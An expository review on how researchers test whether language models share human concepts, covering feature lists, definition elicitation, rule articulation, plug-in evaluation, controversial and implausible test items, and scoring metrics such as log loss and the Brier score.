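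Another possible weakness is the choice of examples. Hampton and Passanisi wanted examples that people would disagree about, so they picked ones of middling typicality. Over a wider range of examples, the twelve features predicted typicality very well, with an average correlation of .80. Over the examples that students rated in Studies 1 and 2, the average was .52, and for science and vegetables it was below .20. If the features barely predict which vegetables are typical, we can't expect a person's opinion of those features to predict much either. But the features did predict typicality well for fish (.90) and sports (.72), and in Study 1 the correlations between the tasks for those categories were only .08 and .00.

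### Predicting each person's answers from their own list

Djalal and colleagues used yes-or-no classifications instead of typicality ratings, which avoids the problem that Armstrong's odd numbers illustrate. In their first study, sixteen people listed properties for eight categories and then picked out the members from sets of pictures. They compared people in pairs, as Hampton and Passanisi had done, and also found no relationship. Pairs whose lists overlapped more did not classify more alike (the correlation was −.07). The correlation was also close to zero (.03) when they measured how similarly two people's lists would rank the pictures, which allows for different wordings that have much the same effect.

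They then tried to predict each person's answers directly. Another group of people had judged which properties applied to which pictures, with four judges for each category. Suppose, to take invented numbers, that Ruth listed "has wheels" and "carries people" for *vehicle*. If all four judges said that a bicycle has wheels and three said that it carries people, the bicycle scores 4 + 3 = 7 on Ruth's own properties. It also gets a separate score on all the properties that other participants listed and Ruth did not. Djalal and colleagues put both scores into a logistic regression, which estimates how the odds of a yes change with each:

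$$\log\frac{P(\text{yes})}{1-P(\text{yes})} = c + 0.87\,x_{\text{own}} + 2.02\,x_{\text{unlisted}}$$

Here $c$ stands for the rest of the model, and each score is in standard deviations. If Ruth would otherwise be equally likely to say yes or no to a picture, a score one standard deviation higher on the properties she listed would raise the probability of a yes from 50% to about 70%. The same increase on the properties she didn't list would instead raise it to about 88%.

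The properties Ruth left out predict her answers better than the ones she gave. Djalal and colleagues' explanation is that people think of only some of the properties they use. The length of the lists may matter too. Together, the participants listed 39 to 53 properties per category, so the unlisted score draws on the ideas of fifteen other people and is probably a better measure of how much an item resembles the category in general. That score could predict Ruth's answers even if she didn't have each of those properties in mind.

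For the same reason, the weight of 0.87 does not show that Ruth's own list predicts her answers better than someone else's would. People mostly agree about which pictures show vehicles, so anyone's list of sensible properties would predict her answers to some extent. To test whether people's own lists did better, Djalal and colleagues shuffled the data 1,000 times, pairing each person's properties with another person's classifications, and reran the regression each time. Excluding shuffles for which the regression did not reach a solution, the weight for a person's own properties was higher in the real data than in 98.69% of the shuffled sets.

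In a second study, 75 people judged whether each of 34 to 39 supplied properties was true of insects, tools or sciences, then classified 24 items in each category. This time the properties people had endorsed strongly predicted their classifications, with a weight of 2.11, while the properties they had rejected had no detectable additional effect. The real weight exceeded the shuffled weight every time. As in the dispute over Reber's letter strings, people showed more knowledge of how they classify when they could recognize the relevant information than when they had to produce it. Comparing people in pairs still gave correlations of only .03 and .06.

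### Why the two analyses disagree

The pairwise comparison and the regression used the same answers, so they can't both be right about whether the link exists. There is good reason to trust the regression more, because the pairwise comparison can miss a link even when everyone applies their own concept perfectly. In the invented example from the opening section, Ruth and Tom weight the features identically but disagree about skateboards, while Ruth and Maria weight them differently but agree about every item. Across the three pairs, similarity on features and similarity on classifications correlate at −.5, although all three people follow their own rules without mistakes.

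Thresholds can't explain Hampton and Passanisi's result, because people don't need a threshold to rate typicality. But people can also disagree about which items have a feature. Hampton remarks that many psychology undergraduates seem to believe that spiders are insects. A student who defines an insect as a small creature with six legs, and wrongly thinks that spiders have six, would classify spiders as insects. A biologist could give the same definition and exclude spiders, and both would be following it.

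An unusual participant also distorts the pairwise comparison more than the regression. Sixteen people form 120 pairs, and each person belongs to fifteen of them, so one participant with eccentric beliefs about the items affects an eighth of the pairs. In the regression, that person's answers are a sixteenth of the total. The regression also uses every answer to every item, while the pairwise comparison first reduces each pair's answers to a single number.

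But the regression is less informative about how strong the link is. The figure of 98.69% reflects how rarely a random pairing did as well as the real one, and a small advantage can produce a figure that high if it is spread over enough answers. For example, the figure could be this high even if Ruth's list were only slightly better than Maria's at predicting what Ruth will call a vehicle.

Part of the advantage may also come from the order of the tasks. Djalal and colleagues had people describe each category before they classified anything, and in the first study they did both in one sitting. Alcock and Simpson's students classified sequences more accurately after putting the meaning into words, so someone who has just typed "has wheels" may well pay more attention to wheels in the pictures that follow. Djalal and colleagues put ten analogy questions between the tasks in their second study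 to reduce any such effect, but people may still remember their descriptions after a few minutes of analogies. Running the same regression with two weeks between the tasks would show how much of the link remains.

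## Testing by definition: how definitions are elicited and scored

How much a definition reveals depends partly on how the tester scores it. Suppose Ruth defines a vehicle as "something that carries people or goods from place to place". An expert could judge whether the definition is right. A researcher could compare the features it mentions with the features other people list. Or a stranger could use it to sort new items, and the researcher could compare the results with how Ruth or other people sort them. A definition can score well by one of these methods and badly by another. Language models add a further problem, because a model may have read the definition it gives.

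### What each score misses

Grading the wording is quick, and *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* counted 94.2% of models' definitions as correct. But an expert grader already knows what a vehicle is, and may not notice that Ruth's definition also covers suitcases and conveyor belts. Graders can also reject a definition that works. In *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (Loo, Pavlick and Feiman, 2025), GPT-4 had to work out rules for sorting objects that were all circles, triangles or rectangles. When the rule was "not circle", GPT-4 wrote "triangle or rectangle". Both pick out the same objects, but a grader looking only at the wording could mark the answer wrong.

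Comparing features allows for different wording, provided someone decides which phrases mean the same thing. It doesn't test how a person combines the features, so Tom would get full marks against Ruth even though they disagree about skateboards. Maria would lose marks even though she classifies everything as Ruth does. People's lists are also a poor answer key, because Djalal and colleagues found that the properties people left out predicted their classifications better than the ones they gave. If the score counts how many of people's features a model mentions, the model can also raise its score by writing a much longer list than any person would.

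Having someone else apply a definition tests whether it serves its purpose, but people fill gaps in the definition with what they already know. If a stranger is told that Ruth's sentence defines "vehicle", they can ignore the sentence and sort cases by their own concept. A researcher therefore needs to remove the word and also measure how well the stranger sorts the cases without the definition.

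Research on how models explain their answers already uses a baseline of this kind. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), one model answers a question and explains its answer, and a separate model predicts the first model's answers to related questions. The explanations improved the predictions for every model tested. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) describes a similar comparison between predictions made before and after seeing explanations, by human users as well as models. These explanations concern single answers rather than word meanings, but the same baseline would work for definitions.

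### Definitions a model has read

A model can get a high score on any of these measures by repeating a good definition it has read. A dictionary entry reads well, contains the usual features, and helps other people sort items as most speakers would. Only a comparison with the model's own classifications could show that the model doesn't follow the entry, and only if the comparison includes items that the model classifies differently than the entry implies.

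People recite definitions too, as some of Vinner and Dreyfus's respondents may have done with the modern definition of a function. But a model has been trained on far more definitions than any student has read, so a correct definition is weaker evidence of how a model uses the word than of how a student does.

Researchers can get around this by testing concepts whose definitions the model has never read. One option is to use words coined after the model's training data ended, as *KoAGE* (2026) does with Korean. In one task, models had to identify how a word was formed. When also given the correct definition, they did better on words from after the cutoff than on older ones. The researchers suggest that models keep their existing analysis of a familiar word even when given the correct definition, so memory can lower a model's score as well as raise it. New words are still an imperfect control,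 because many combine familiar parts that let a model guess the meaning.

### Stating a rule learned from examples

Another option is to invent a rule, let a model learn it from examples, and ask the model to state it. Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans (2024) built a dataset for this, ArticulateRules, in *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?* They did most of the work by June 2023, so the scores are outdated, but the design is still instructive.

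Each text was a string of five words or digits, and a typical rule was "contains the word 'lizard'". To check that a model was using this rule and not a similar one, Sherburn and colleagues also tested it on altered strings, for example with "receive" misspelled or "cat" replaced by the Spanish "gato". They trained GPT-3 until it classified more than 90% of both ordinary and altered strings correctly for ten rules. When they asked it to state the rules, it got none right. After further training on correct explanations, it still scored 0% on seven of the ten rules and exceeded 15% on only one.

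GPT-3 did somewhat better when it only had to choose between two written rules. After training on that task, it beat chance on nine of the ten. As with Reber's letter strings, an easier way of reporting revealed knowledge that an open question had not.

Sherburn and colleagues also tested models without extra training, giving them the labeled examples in the prompt. On the three rules for which each model classified strings most accurately, GPT-3 stated the rule correctly 7% of the time and GPT-4 did so 72% of the time. The graders compared each answer with the expected explanation, but accepted a different rule if it described the model's behavior over a wide range of strings.

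The examples were still in the prompt when GPT-4 stated the rule, so it could have worked out the rule from them without reporting how it had labeled the strings. A good score therefore shows that a model can put a pattern into words, but not that it can describe its own classifications.

Loo and colleagues compared the rules GPT-4 stated with the labels it gave. They showed it sets of objects such as "medium blue rectangle", labeled by a hidden rule, and had it state the rule before labeling the next set. They then turned the stated rules into code and ran the code on the same objects. For 34 hidden rules built from "and", "or", "not" and similar terms, the code matched GPT-4's own labels 96.3% of the time, but only 15 of its 34 final rules were equivalent to the hidden ones. When the hidden rule was "blue or small", for example, GPT-4's final rule was small triangles and rectangles, which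 matched only 70% of the labels it had seen.

So GPT-4's definitions were often wrong but still described its own labeling. The 96.3% is probably inflated, because GPT-4 wrote each rule just before labeling and may have been following it. There is also no human figure to compare with the 15 out of 34. The psychologists who first ran the task with people also asked for their rules but did not analyze the answers, which were generally much less specific than the rules people seemed to be applying.

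In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) designed a test in which models could rely on neither recalled text nor visible examples. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on choices by 100 imaginary people. "Macbeth", for example, always chose between condos that differed in five attributes, including ceiling height and floor area. For each person, the researchers gave every attribute a random weight between −100 and +100, so Macbeth was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones. They never showed the models these weights.

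After training, Plunkett and colleagues estimated how heavily each model weighed each attribute in its new choices, and in separate conversations asked the model to report those weights. The reported and estimated weights correlated at .54 for GPT-4o and .50 for GPT-4o-mini. For the original models, which had not learned the preferences, the correlations were .10 and −.01, so common sense about condos explains very little of the result. Training the models to report the weights for half of the imaginary people raised the correlations for the other half to about .75.

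This method scores the features a model states against the model's own behavior, which gives much better evidence than a recited definition. But unlike choosing the better of two condos, deciding what counts as a vehicle requires a threshold. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) summarizes the research since ArticulateRules as showing that models can sometimes state rules they have learned implicitly, and that training can improve this ability.

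### Explaining a new word

Researchers can also teach a model a new word and then ask the model to define it. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues added a word to the vocabulary of Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, and adjusted only the list of numbers that represents that word. The training data paired requests using the word with answers that fit its meaning, such as one-sentence answers, but included no description of what the word meant.

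Gemma could nevertheless describe some of these words. For one that produced deliberately wrong answers, it wrote of "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers". To check such descriptions, Hewitt and colleagues put the description in the prompt in place of the word and measured whether the answers changed in the same way. They call this *plug-in evaluation*. If $b$ is the model's usual score on some measure, $t$ the score of the training examples, and $x$ the score with the description in place, then the description closes this share of the gap:

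$$\frac{x-b}{t-b}$$

Gemma's answers normally averaged 42.9 sentences, and the one-sentence training examples averaged 1.2. A description that brought the average down to 15.8 would close about 65% of the gap, since (15.8 − 42.9) / (1.2 − 42.9) ≈ 0.65.

The figure of 15.8 comes from an early experiment in which the description was the single word "lack". Gemma had offered it as a synonym for the new word that produced one-sentence answers. A human grader would surely have marked it wrong, and Hewitt and colleagues at first thought it odd. But when they asked Gemma for "a lack answer" to a request for a tiramisu recipe, it listed a few ingredients and "Repeat". The word also shortened the answers of a different model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, from a median of 37 sentences to 4. *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, a blog post about the same work, adds that "lack" captured the new word's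 terse tone better than an explicit request for a single sentence.

A definition can therefore work for one audience but not another. A test of whether a model shares a concept with people should have people apply the model's definition.

Across seven simple concepts, including flattery, refusal and long answers, the trained word closed 92% of the gap on average. Long descriptions closed 83% and the best single-word synonym closed 39%, so the score depends on how the researchers ask for a definition. To produce each long description, Gemma answered twelve questions about the word, and a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, condensed the answers. Gemma's answers sometimes displayed the behavior as well as describing it, so Gemini may have drawn on behavior that Gemma never described. Hewitt and colleagues suspect this happened with a word that made Gemma overuse "like". Even so, the description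 for that word closed only 32% of the gap, against 103% for the word itself. According to the blog post, nobody yet knows under what conditions models can describe what they have learned.

### Recovering a definition from labels

A definition can also pass between two models without anyone grading it. Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, had one model, the transmitter $T$, label texts yes or no under a prompt $p$, such as "does this joke end with a surprise?" A second model, the receiver $R$, saw the labeled texts but not the prompt, and wrote the prompt $p'$ that it thought had produced the labels. The transmitter then used $p'$ to label texts that the receiver had not seen. In symbols, with $D$ for the set of texts the receiver saw:

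$$m_i = T(x_i;\,p), \qquad p' = R(\{(x_i, m_i)\}_{i \in D}), \qquad m'_j = T(x_j;\,p') \ \text{ for } j \notin D$$

If the receiver has recovered the concept, the labels $m'$ should resemble the labels $m$ that the original prompt gives to the same held-out texts. Spangher and colleagues measure this by mutual information, which is how much knowing one label reduces uncertainty about the other:

$$I(m;m') = \sum_{a,b} P(a,b)\,\log_2 \frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}$$

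Here $a$ and $b$ each stand for yes or no, and $P(a,b)$ is the share of held-out texts labeled $a$ under the original prompt and $b$ under the reconstructed one. Suppose there are 100 held-out jokes, with these invented results:

| | Reconstructed prompt: yes | Reconstructed prompt: no |
|---|---|---|
| **Original prompt: yes** | 40 | 10 |
| **Original prompt: no** | 10 | 40 |

Each prompt yields a yes for half of the jokes, so if the labels were unrelated, each cell would hold 25 jokes. The two cells where the prompts agree contribute 0.4 × log₂(0.4/0.25), or about 0.271, each. The two where they disagree contribute 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.25), or about −0.132, each. The total is 0.28 bits. Perfect agreement would give 1 bit and unrelated labels would give 0. If the original prompt yielded a yes for only ten jokes in a hundred, even perfect agreement would give only 0.47 bits, because the original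 labels would contain less information.

A receiver that got every label backwards would also score 1 bit. Spangher and colleagues therefore report accuracy as well, and in one check, reversed labelings supplied only 1.3% of the total information. For comparison, they run the procedure with shuffled labels and with "planted" rules that a computer can check, such as whether a text contains a question mark.

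The real scores are far below the one in the example. In one test on about sixty concepts, the average score was .052 bits. With evenly split labels, that corresponds to agreement on about 63% of texts, compared with 50% for guessing.

Spangher and colleagues chose not to compare the reconstructed prompt with the original, because the labeled texts contain traces of the original's phrasing. A receiver can use these traces to write a prompt that sounds right without being able to apply it, and a judge who compares wording will score it highly for the resemblance. Judges are also sensitive to phrasing in general. When the researchers had a strong model decide whether texts met various criteria, 46% of its verdicts changed when they added a definition to the criterion's name.

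Offering the receiver a choice of four prompts worked no better. As a check, Spangher and colleagues replaced the labels with ones from an unrelated rule, such as whether the text contained a digit. Llama-3.1-8B still picked the original concept 45% of the time, compared with 47% with the real labels and 25% by chance. It was evidently choosing whichever concept was plausible for that sort of text. On the reconstruction measure, the same substitution cut the score from .044 bits to .013.

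A high score doesn't prove that the receiver learned the right concept. If the transmitter judged "concise wording" by text length alone, a receiver could recover that rule and score well. The measure is also better for comparing prompts than for comparing concepts. For a single concept, prompts with higher scores tended to agree better with labels derived from human commentary, but across concepts the relationship was too weak to distinguish from chance.

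### Which concepts resist definition

Spangher and colleagues studied 1,270 concepts that people might use to judge jokes, stories, news pages, peer reviews, patents and other writing. They ran fourteen models with between 1.2 and 73 billion parameters and plotted performance on each concept against a general measure of capability. They sorted the resulting curves into three classes:

| Class | Concepts | As models become more capable | Typical content |
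|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | 884 | Performance is still climbing | Structure of a whole text, such as a coherent fictional world |
| Reaches | 321 | It levels off, but not clearly below a threshold | Local patterns, such as a setup and punchline |
| Bounded | 65 | It levels off below the threshold | Identity and social groups, such as a comedian's persona |

They suggest that the bounded concepts depend on knowledge people gain by belonging to a community, and that words may not be enough to give a model this knowledge.

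The classes, however, are based on agreement between models rather than on the reconstruction measure. According to the paper's appendix, each model labeled texts using the concept's short definition, so no receiver had to infer anything, and the researchers correlated its labels with the average labels of the other models. A bounded concept is thus one on which models given the same definition stop converging as they improve. On the reconstruction measure, bounded concepts did about as well as matched concepts from the other classes. With Llama-70B, the median scores were .106 and .088 bits for concepts where the transmitter had given at least two of each label.

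Whether a concept counts as bounded also depends on the threshold, which is the level of agreement that the three strongest models reach on the planted rules. The threshold ranges from .36 for patents to .79 for humor, so a concept that levels off at .6 could be bounded among jokes but not among patents. Of the 65 bounded concepts, 41 are in humor. Other ways of measuring capability give between 12 and 273 bounded concepts. When Spangher and colleagues split the texts into two halves, only 15 of the 65 were bounded in both.

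GPT-5.6, a much stronger model, did not rise above the threshold on any of the 65 concepts, but it rose above it on only one of 65 matched concepts from the other classes. It also agreed less with the other models on the planted rules, although it labeled them more accurately than the best of the fourteen. A model can therefore score lower on this measure because it is right where weaker models are wrong.

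### Whether people do better

Spangher and colleagues searched for published studies of how well people agree on the bounded concepts, and found studies for 37 of the 65. Agreement was high for 8, moderate for 20 and low for 9, so people agreed at least moderately on 76% of the 37. For example, trained annotators largely agreed about whom a dark-humor meme was mocking. The researchers conclude that these are limits of this family of models, not of language in general.

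That conclusion is plausible, but the comparison is loose because people and models judged different texts, and often different concepts. For example, the closest study to judging a comedian's use of personal history had annotators decide whether forum posts disclosed the author's own medical condition. Most of the high agreement figures come from trained coders with a fixed codebook, and untrained people agree much less. The coders may have learned things from practice and discussion that a written definition could not convey.

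The standard also differs. A study of people counted as showing moderate agreement if its agreement statistic reached .40. On a similar statistic, the three strongest models typically scored .24 on bounded concepts and .35 on rising ones, both of which would be low by that standard. People do not do reliably better on rising concepts either. Among the 679 reaches and rising concepts for which the researchers found a study, people agreed poorly on 53%, although many of the studies had rated a whole story or joke rather than the particular quality in question.

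### Where the failure might lie

A receiver may fail to recover a rule because the transmitter didn't apply it. If a model is given a definition of parody but labels texts by some other criterion, no receiver can recover parody from its labels. Models labeled the bounded concepts consistently when Spangher and colleagues varied the prompt format, which rules out simple noise but not the possibility that a model consistently applied the wrong criterion.

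The receiver may also be unable to work out or express the rule. A receiver with a billion parameters recovered the planted rules no better than chance, and larger ones improved steadily without becoming perfect. These failures reflect the receivers' limits, since a rule like "contains a question mark" is easy to define. Giving a 14-billion-parameter receiver 90 labeled texts instead of 30 didn't help with the bounded concepts, so having too few examples is probably not the main problem, at least up to 90.

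Spangher and colleagues developed a method that searches for better prompts by combining short instructions, and estimates how much further improvement is possible. It can't find changes that don't break down into short instructions, such as a change of tone, and its estimates cover only the kinds of instruction it samples. According to the appendix, the curves behind the three classes use each concept's own definition, which is typically under twenty words long. A longer or better definition might have moved some concepts out of the bounded class.

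Some concepts may have failed because of the texts used to test them. The humor concepts include recurring bits and personas that a comedian keeps up over many performances, but the researchers had tested them on short, anonymous jokes from Reddit. When they switched to longer published humor pieces, the reconstruction score for bounded concepts rose from .022 to .064 bits with a 14-billion-parameter model, while matched concepts showed no gain. Satire and parody, which were among the concepts that improved most, had apparently been hard to convey because the jokes contained so few examples of them.

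Even with suitable texts, thirty labels may fit several rules, and a receiver will tend to choose the simplest. If every parody in the set is also satirical, the receiver can't tell from the labels which of the two the transmitter meant. Spangher and colleagues have not yet tried choosing texts that would separate each concept from its nearest neighbor.

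## Testing by classification: which items to choose and how to score them

Classification tests of everyday words also need items that separate similar concepts. If Ruth and Tom disagree about whether skateboards are vehicles, a tester who asks only about cars, buses and bananas will not discover it, because both would say that cars and buses are vehicles and bananas are not.

### Why random items miss small differences

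Suppose two people's concepts differ on a share $d$ of all the items a tester might ask about. If the tester picks $n$ items at random, the probability that they all miss the difference is

$$(1-d)^n$$

If Ruth and Tom differ on 2% of items, a test of fifty random items will show no difference with probability .98⁵⁰, or about .36. If the tester instead picks five items from a set of edge cases, and Ruth and Tom differ on half of that set, the probability falls to .5⁵, or about .03. The tester would need about 172 random items to get a probability that low.

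Choosing good edge cases requires some idea of where the concepts differ. Comparing two computer models first is one way to get this, since questioning them takes little effort. *Controversial stimuli* (2019), a paper on image recognition, proposes showing people images that two models classify differently. People's answers can't agree with both models, so each image provides evidence against at least one of them.

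*Distinguishing representational geometries with controversial stimuli* (2022) applied this method to six neural networks that predicted people's judgments of how different two faces are. The networks had the same architecture but different training. Neither random pairs nor pairs chosen to cover a wide range of differences showed any one network to be more accurate than all the others. On pairs chosen because the networks disagreed about them, one network was significantly more accurate than the other five.

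The researchers used these pairs to compare the networks, not to measure each network's overall accuracy. Scores on edge cases shouldn't be treated as a measure of overall agreement either. Ruth and Tom agree on 98% of all items but on only half of the edge cases. If edge cases make up 4% of all items and account for all the disagreement, Ruth and Tom's overall disagreement rate is .04 × .5, or 2%. A tester who doesn't know how common edge cases are can't calculate the overall rate from the edge-case score.

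Choosing items on which models disagree also hides any mistake the models share. If two models both counted words as vehicles, this method would never select "word" as a test item.

With only a few edge cases, people who share a concept can also appear to have different ones. When asked again after a month, the Belgian students in Verheyen, White and Égré's experiment changed 16% of their answers about mostly borderline fish, sports and tools. If the changes were independent, a student answering five such questions twice would have a 58% chance of changing at least one answer (1 − .84⁵). One mismatch between Ruth and Tom in five edge cases is therefore weak evidence of a lasting difference. Fifty edge cases would give much better evidence, because a student would change about eight answers, while two people whose concepts differ on half of the items would disagree on about 25.

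### Typical, borderline and implausible items

A typical item, such as a car, has a clear correct answer. A model that got it wrong would have a serious problem, but a correct answer is weak evidence that the model shares the concept. Almost any concept of a vehicle includes cars, whether it emphasizes wheels, engines or carrying people. Rane, Lake and Griffiths (2026) also argue, in *Investigating Concept Alignment Using Implausible Category Members*, that a model is likely to answer a question such as "Is a car a vehicle?" by recalling patterns in its training data.

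Borderline items separate similar concepts much better than clear ones, because people with slightly different thresholds or priorities answer them differently. But when people disagree about an item, as they do about elevators, no single answer is correct.

An *implausible member* is an item that people firmly exclude and that few texts discuss, such as an olive as a vehicle. The correct answer is clear, and a model is unlikely to have read it, because people have little reason to write that an olive is not a vehicle. However, these items detect only gross errors, since Ruth, Tom and Maria would all reject the olive.

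Rane and colleagues took their items from a study by Eleanor Rosch and Carolyn Mervis, which listed twenty examples each of furniture, vehicles, fruit, weapons, vegetables and clothing. They asked models whether items belonged to their own categories and to the wrong ones, then compared the answers with those of human participants. Pairing all 120 items with all six categories gives 120 questions about an item's own category and 600 about the wrong ones.

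Models differed from people on a range of concepts. They classified "words" as vehicles and as clothing, several vegetables as fruit, and items from other categories as weapons.

### Whether an odd answer reflects an odd concept

The models may have given some of these answers because they read the questions figuratively. Rosch and Mervis included "words" in their list of weapons, though words are weapons only in a figurative sense. English speakers also call words a vehicle for ideas and talk about clothing a thought in words. A model that classifies words as vehicles may be using that sense, and might still answer no if asked whether a person can ride in one.

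The other errors have similar explanations. "Is a truck a weapon?" can mean "Can someone use a truck as a weapon?", and developers train models to watch for dangerous uses of ordinary things. Rosch and Mervis list tomatoes, pumpkins and eggplants as vegetables, but botanists class them as fruits, so a model that calls a pumpkin a fruit agrees with botanists while departing from ordinary usage.

People in the study judged the same items, so even a difference in interpretation is a difference between models and people, though it would need a different remedy. A tester could add "literally" to the question, or ask how many passengers a word can carry. If the odd answers disappeared, the model would probably have the usual concept of a vehicle but read short questions in an unusual way.

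A model may also tend to say yes to any question. Mismatched questions can reveal this tendency because the correct answer is nearly always no, but typical items can't, since the correct answer is yes. But a general tendency to agree would produce errors in every category, whereas the errors Rane and colleagues single out involve particular items and categories.

Rane and colleagues also show that the misclassifications lead to problematic behavior in later tasks, with implications for AI safety. This makes it less likely that the errors are only a quirk of short, strange questions. The model may still have understood the wording differently than intended, because an instruction can be as ambiguous as a question. Suppose someone tells a model to remove weapons from a list of goods for sale, and it removes the screwdrivers. Its concept of a weapon may be too broad, or it may have taken the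 instruction to cover anything that could hurt someone, though the effect on the seller is the same in both cases.

A model's internal activity might help to separate the two explanations. In *Is This Just Fantasy?*, Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2026) identified patterns inside language models that distinguish sentences about possible things from sentences about impossible or nonsensical ones. If a model classifies words as vehicles, but its internal activity for "a word is a vehicle" looks like its activity for nonsense, its answer is probably a matter of interpretation. Lepori and colleagues studied the plausibility of events, so researchers would need to check that the patterns also work for statements about categories.

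### Scoring answers when people disagree

Implausible members are easy to score because nearly everyone gives the same answer. With borderline items, a tester has to decide how to treat the minority's answers.

The simplest scoring method counts the majority answer as correct. *Label Authority in Speech Emotion Recognition* (2026), a paper on judgments of emotion in recorded speech, points out that this discards the minority's answers, hides the size of the majority and requires an outside rule for ties. When a tie is broken this way, a model can lose a point for an answer that was as common as the one marked correct.

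Alternatively, the tester can compare the model's probability of saying yes with the proportion of people who say yes. The table below uses invented data for three models. The confident model gives the majority answer to every item with near certainty. The hedging model stays close to the human proportions but favors the minority answer on one narrowly split item. The reluctant model's probability of saying yes is exactly half the human proportion for every item.

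| | People saying yes | Confident model | Hedging model | Reluctant model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | .98 | .99 | .95 | .49 |
| Skateboard | .60 | .95 | .55 | .30 |
| Elevator | .55 | .95 | .45 | .275 |
| Wheelbarrow | .40 | .05 | .45 | .20 |
| Olive | .02 | .01 | .05 | .01 |
| **Accuracy against the majority** | | 100% | 80% | 40% |
| **Correlation with the proportion** | | .81 | .99 | 1.00 |
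| **Log loss (lower is better)** | | 1.17 | 0.66 | 0.96 |

*Log loss* penalizes a model for giving a low probability to answers that people actually give. If $h_i$ is the proportion of people who say yes to item $i$ and $p_i$ is the model's probability of saying yes, then the log loss over $n$ items is

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[h_i\log_2 p_i+(1-h_i)\log_2(1-p_i)\Big]$$

Each of the three scores ranks a different model first. The confident model has the highest accuracy, because accuracy depends only on which side of 50% each probability falls. The reluctant model has the highest correlation, because it puts the items in the right order and relative spacing, although it would usually answer that a car is not a vehicle. The hedging model has the best log loss, because its probabilities are closest to the human proportions overall.

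Even a perfect model would have a log loss above zero on these items. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) explains that log loss equals the model's distance from the human proportions plus a constant that depends only on how divided people are. Here the constant is 0.64, so the hedging model is 0.02 above the minimum, the reluctant model 0.31 and the confident model 0.52. The paper illustrates the same problem with accuracy using two models that choose the same majority answer, although one is eight times as far from the human distribution as the other.

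If the confident model had given the skateboard a probability of exactly 0 or 1, its log loss would be infinite, because some people say yes and some say no. The soft Brier score penalizes such errors less severely. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) defines it as the average squared difference between the model's distribution and people's. On the invented data, it also ranks the hedging model first (.01), but it puts the confident model (.16) slightly ahead of the reluctant one (.18), reversing their order under log loss.

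Researchers sometimes compare only how uncertain people and models are. *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (2026) measures this by entropy, which is zero when everyone gives the same answer and highest when people split evenly. Entropy shows whether a model is uncertain about the same items as people, but not whether it favors the same answers. A model that gave olives a .98 chance of being vehicles and cars a .02 chance would have the same entropies as the people in the table.

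None of these scores directly tests whether a model differs from people more than people differ from one another. To test this, a tester can treat the model as one more respondent and draw one answer from it for each item. On the five items in the table, two people chosen at random would agree 69% of the time. The confident model would agree with a randomly chosen person 73% of the time, the hedging model 68% and the reluctant model 59%. Only the reluctant model differs noticeably more from people than they do from each other, despite its perfect correlation.

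The right score depends on what the model is for. Log loss and the soft Brier score suit a model meant to estimate how a whole population would answer. They would be unfair to a model that only has to use words as an ordinary speaker does, because most individual speakers would also score badly on them. For example, if Ruth always says that an elevator is a vehicle, her log loss is infinite as soon as one person in the population disagrees.

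### Where the probabilities come from

The human proportions are only estimates. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) compares models with people's judgments of 138 items, with an average of thirty judgments per item. If 54% of a population would say yes to an item, a majority of a random sample of thirty people will say no about a quarter of the time. Scoring models against the sample's majority will therefore sometimes penalize a model for agreeing with the population. Closely divided items need larger samples, or a score that gives little weight to small differences around 50%.

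The model's probabilities depend on how the tester obtains them. *Prompting from the bench* derives them from the probabilities a model assigns to the words of possible answers, and tries four ways of converting these into a single judgment. A tester could instead ask the same question many times and count the answers, which can give a different result. *VAQUUM* (2025) tested whether models that process images and text use words such as "few" and "many" as people do, and found that their agreement with people depended on the evaluation method.

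Some models have resembled the confident one in the table. *Human-Model Divergence in the Handling of Vagueness* (Stengel-Eskin, Guallar-Blasco and Van Durme, 2021) studied yes-or-no questions about photographs, such as "Is it cloudy?" People answered by moving a slider between "no" and "yes". When the researchers ordered the photographs by average rating, the ratings rose in a smooth S-shaped curve, with hedged answers in the middle. The outputs of LXMERT, a model from 2019, stayed near 0 or 1 for the same photographs. LXMERT was also less accurate on borderline photographs for nearly every word tested, partly because the answer key required a yes or a no.

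Stengel-Eskin and colleagues suggest that the cause is the training data, which has only yes-or-no labels, even for photographs where "somewhat" would be a better answer. They found the same pattern with text. They asked ten people to rate each of 96 statements, such as "a T-shirt is a close-fitting pullover shirt", and trained simple classifiers to judge the same statements from the internal representations of three language models. People hedged on some statements, while the classifiers' outputs again clustered at the extremes. These models are much older and weaker than current ones, so the results are better evidence of how training labels can cause overconfidence than of how models behave now.

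### Broad categories and typicality

A model can sort most items into the right categories without agreeing with people about which are the best examples. Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, compared more than forty models with human data from three classic studies, including McCloskey and Glucksberg's. Together, the studies covered 1,049 items in 34 categories. Shani and colleagues analyzed the models' embeddings of the words rather than asking the models questions.

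The researchers first used an algorithm to group the items by the similarity of their embeddings, then compared the groups with the human categories. They scored the match by adjusted mutual information, which is about 0 for chance agreement and 1 for a perfect match. The models averaged about .55, each measured at its best layer. BERT-large, an older model with 340 million parameters, scored .60, matching or beating models a hundred times larger.

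Shani and colleagues tested typicality by measuring how similar each item's embedding was to the embedding of its category name, such as "robin" to "bird", and correlating the results with people's typicality ratings. The correlation was .38 for BERT but below .2 for most models. The layers that separated the categories best matched people's ratings less closely than the models' initial embeddings did. Shani and colleagues conclude that models capture the boundaries of human categories but miss much of their internal structure.

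The first part of that conclusion is too strong, because the algorithm puts every item into some group. It therefore tests which category an item most resembles, not where any category ends. It could group chess with tennis even if the model would answer "no" when asked whether chess is a sport. Ruth and Tom could also produce identical groups while disagreeing about whether a skateboard is a vehicle.

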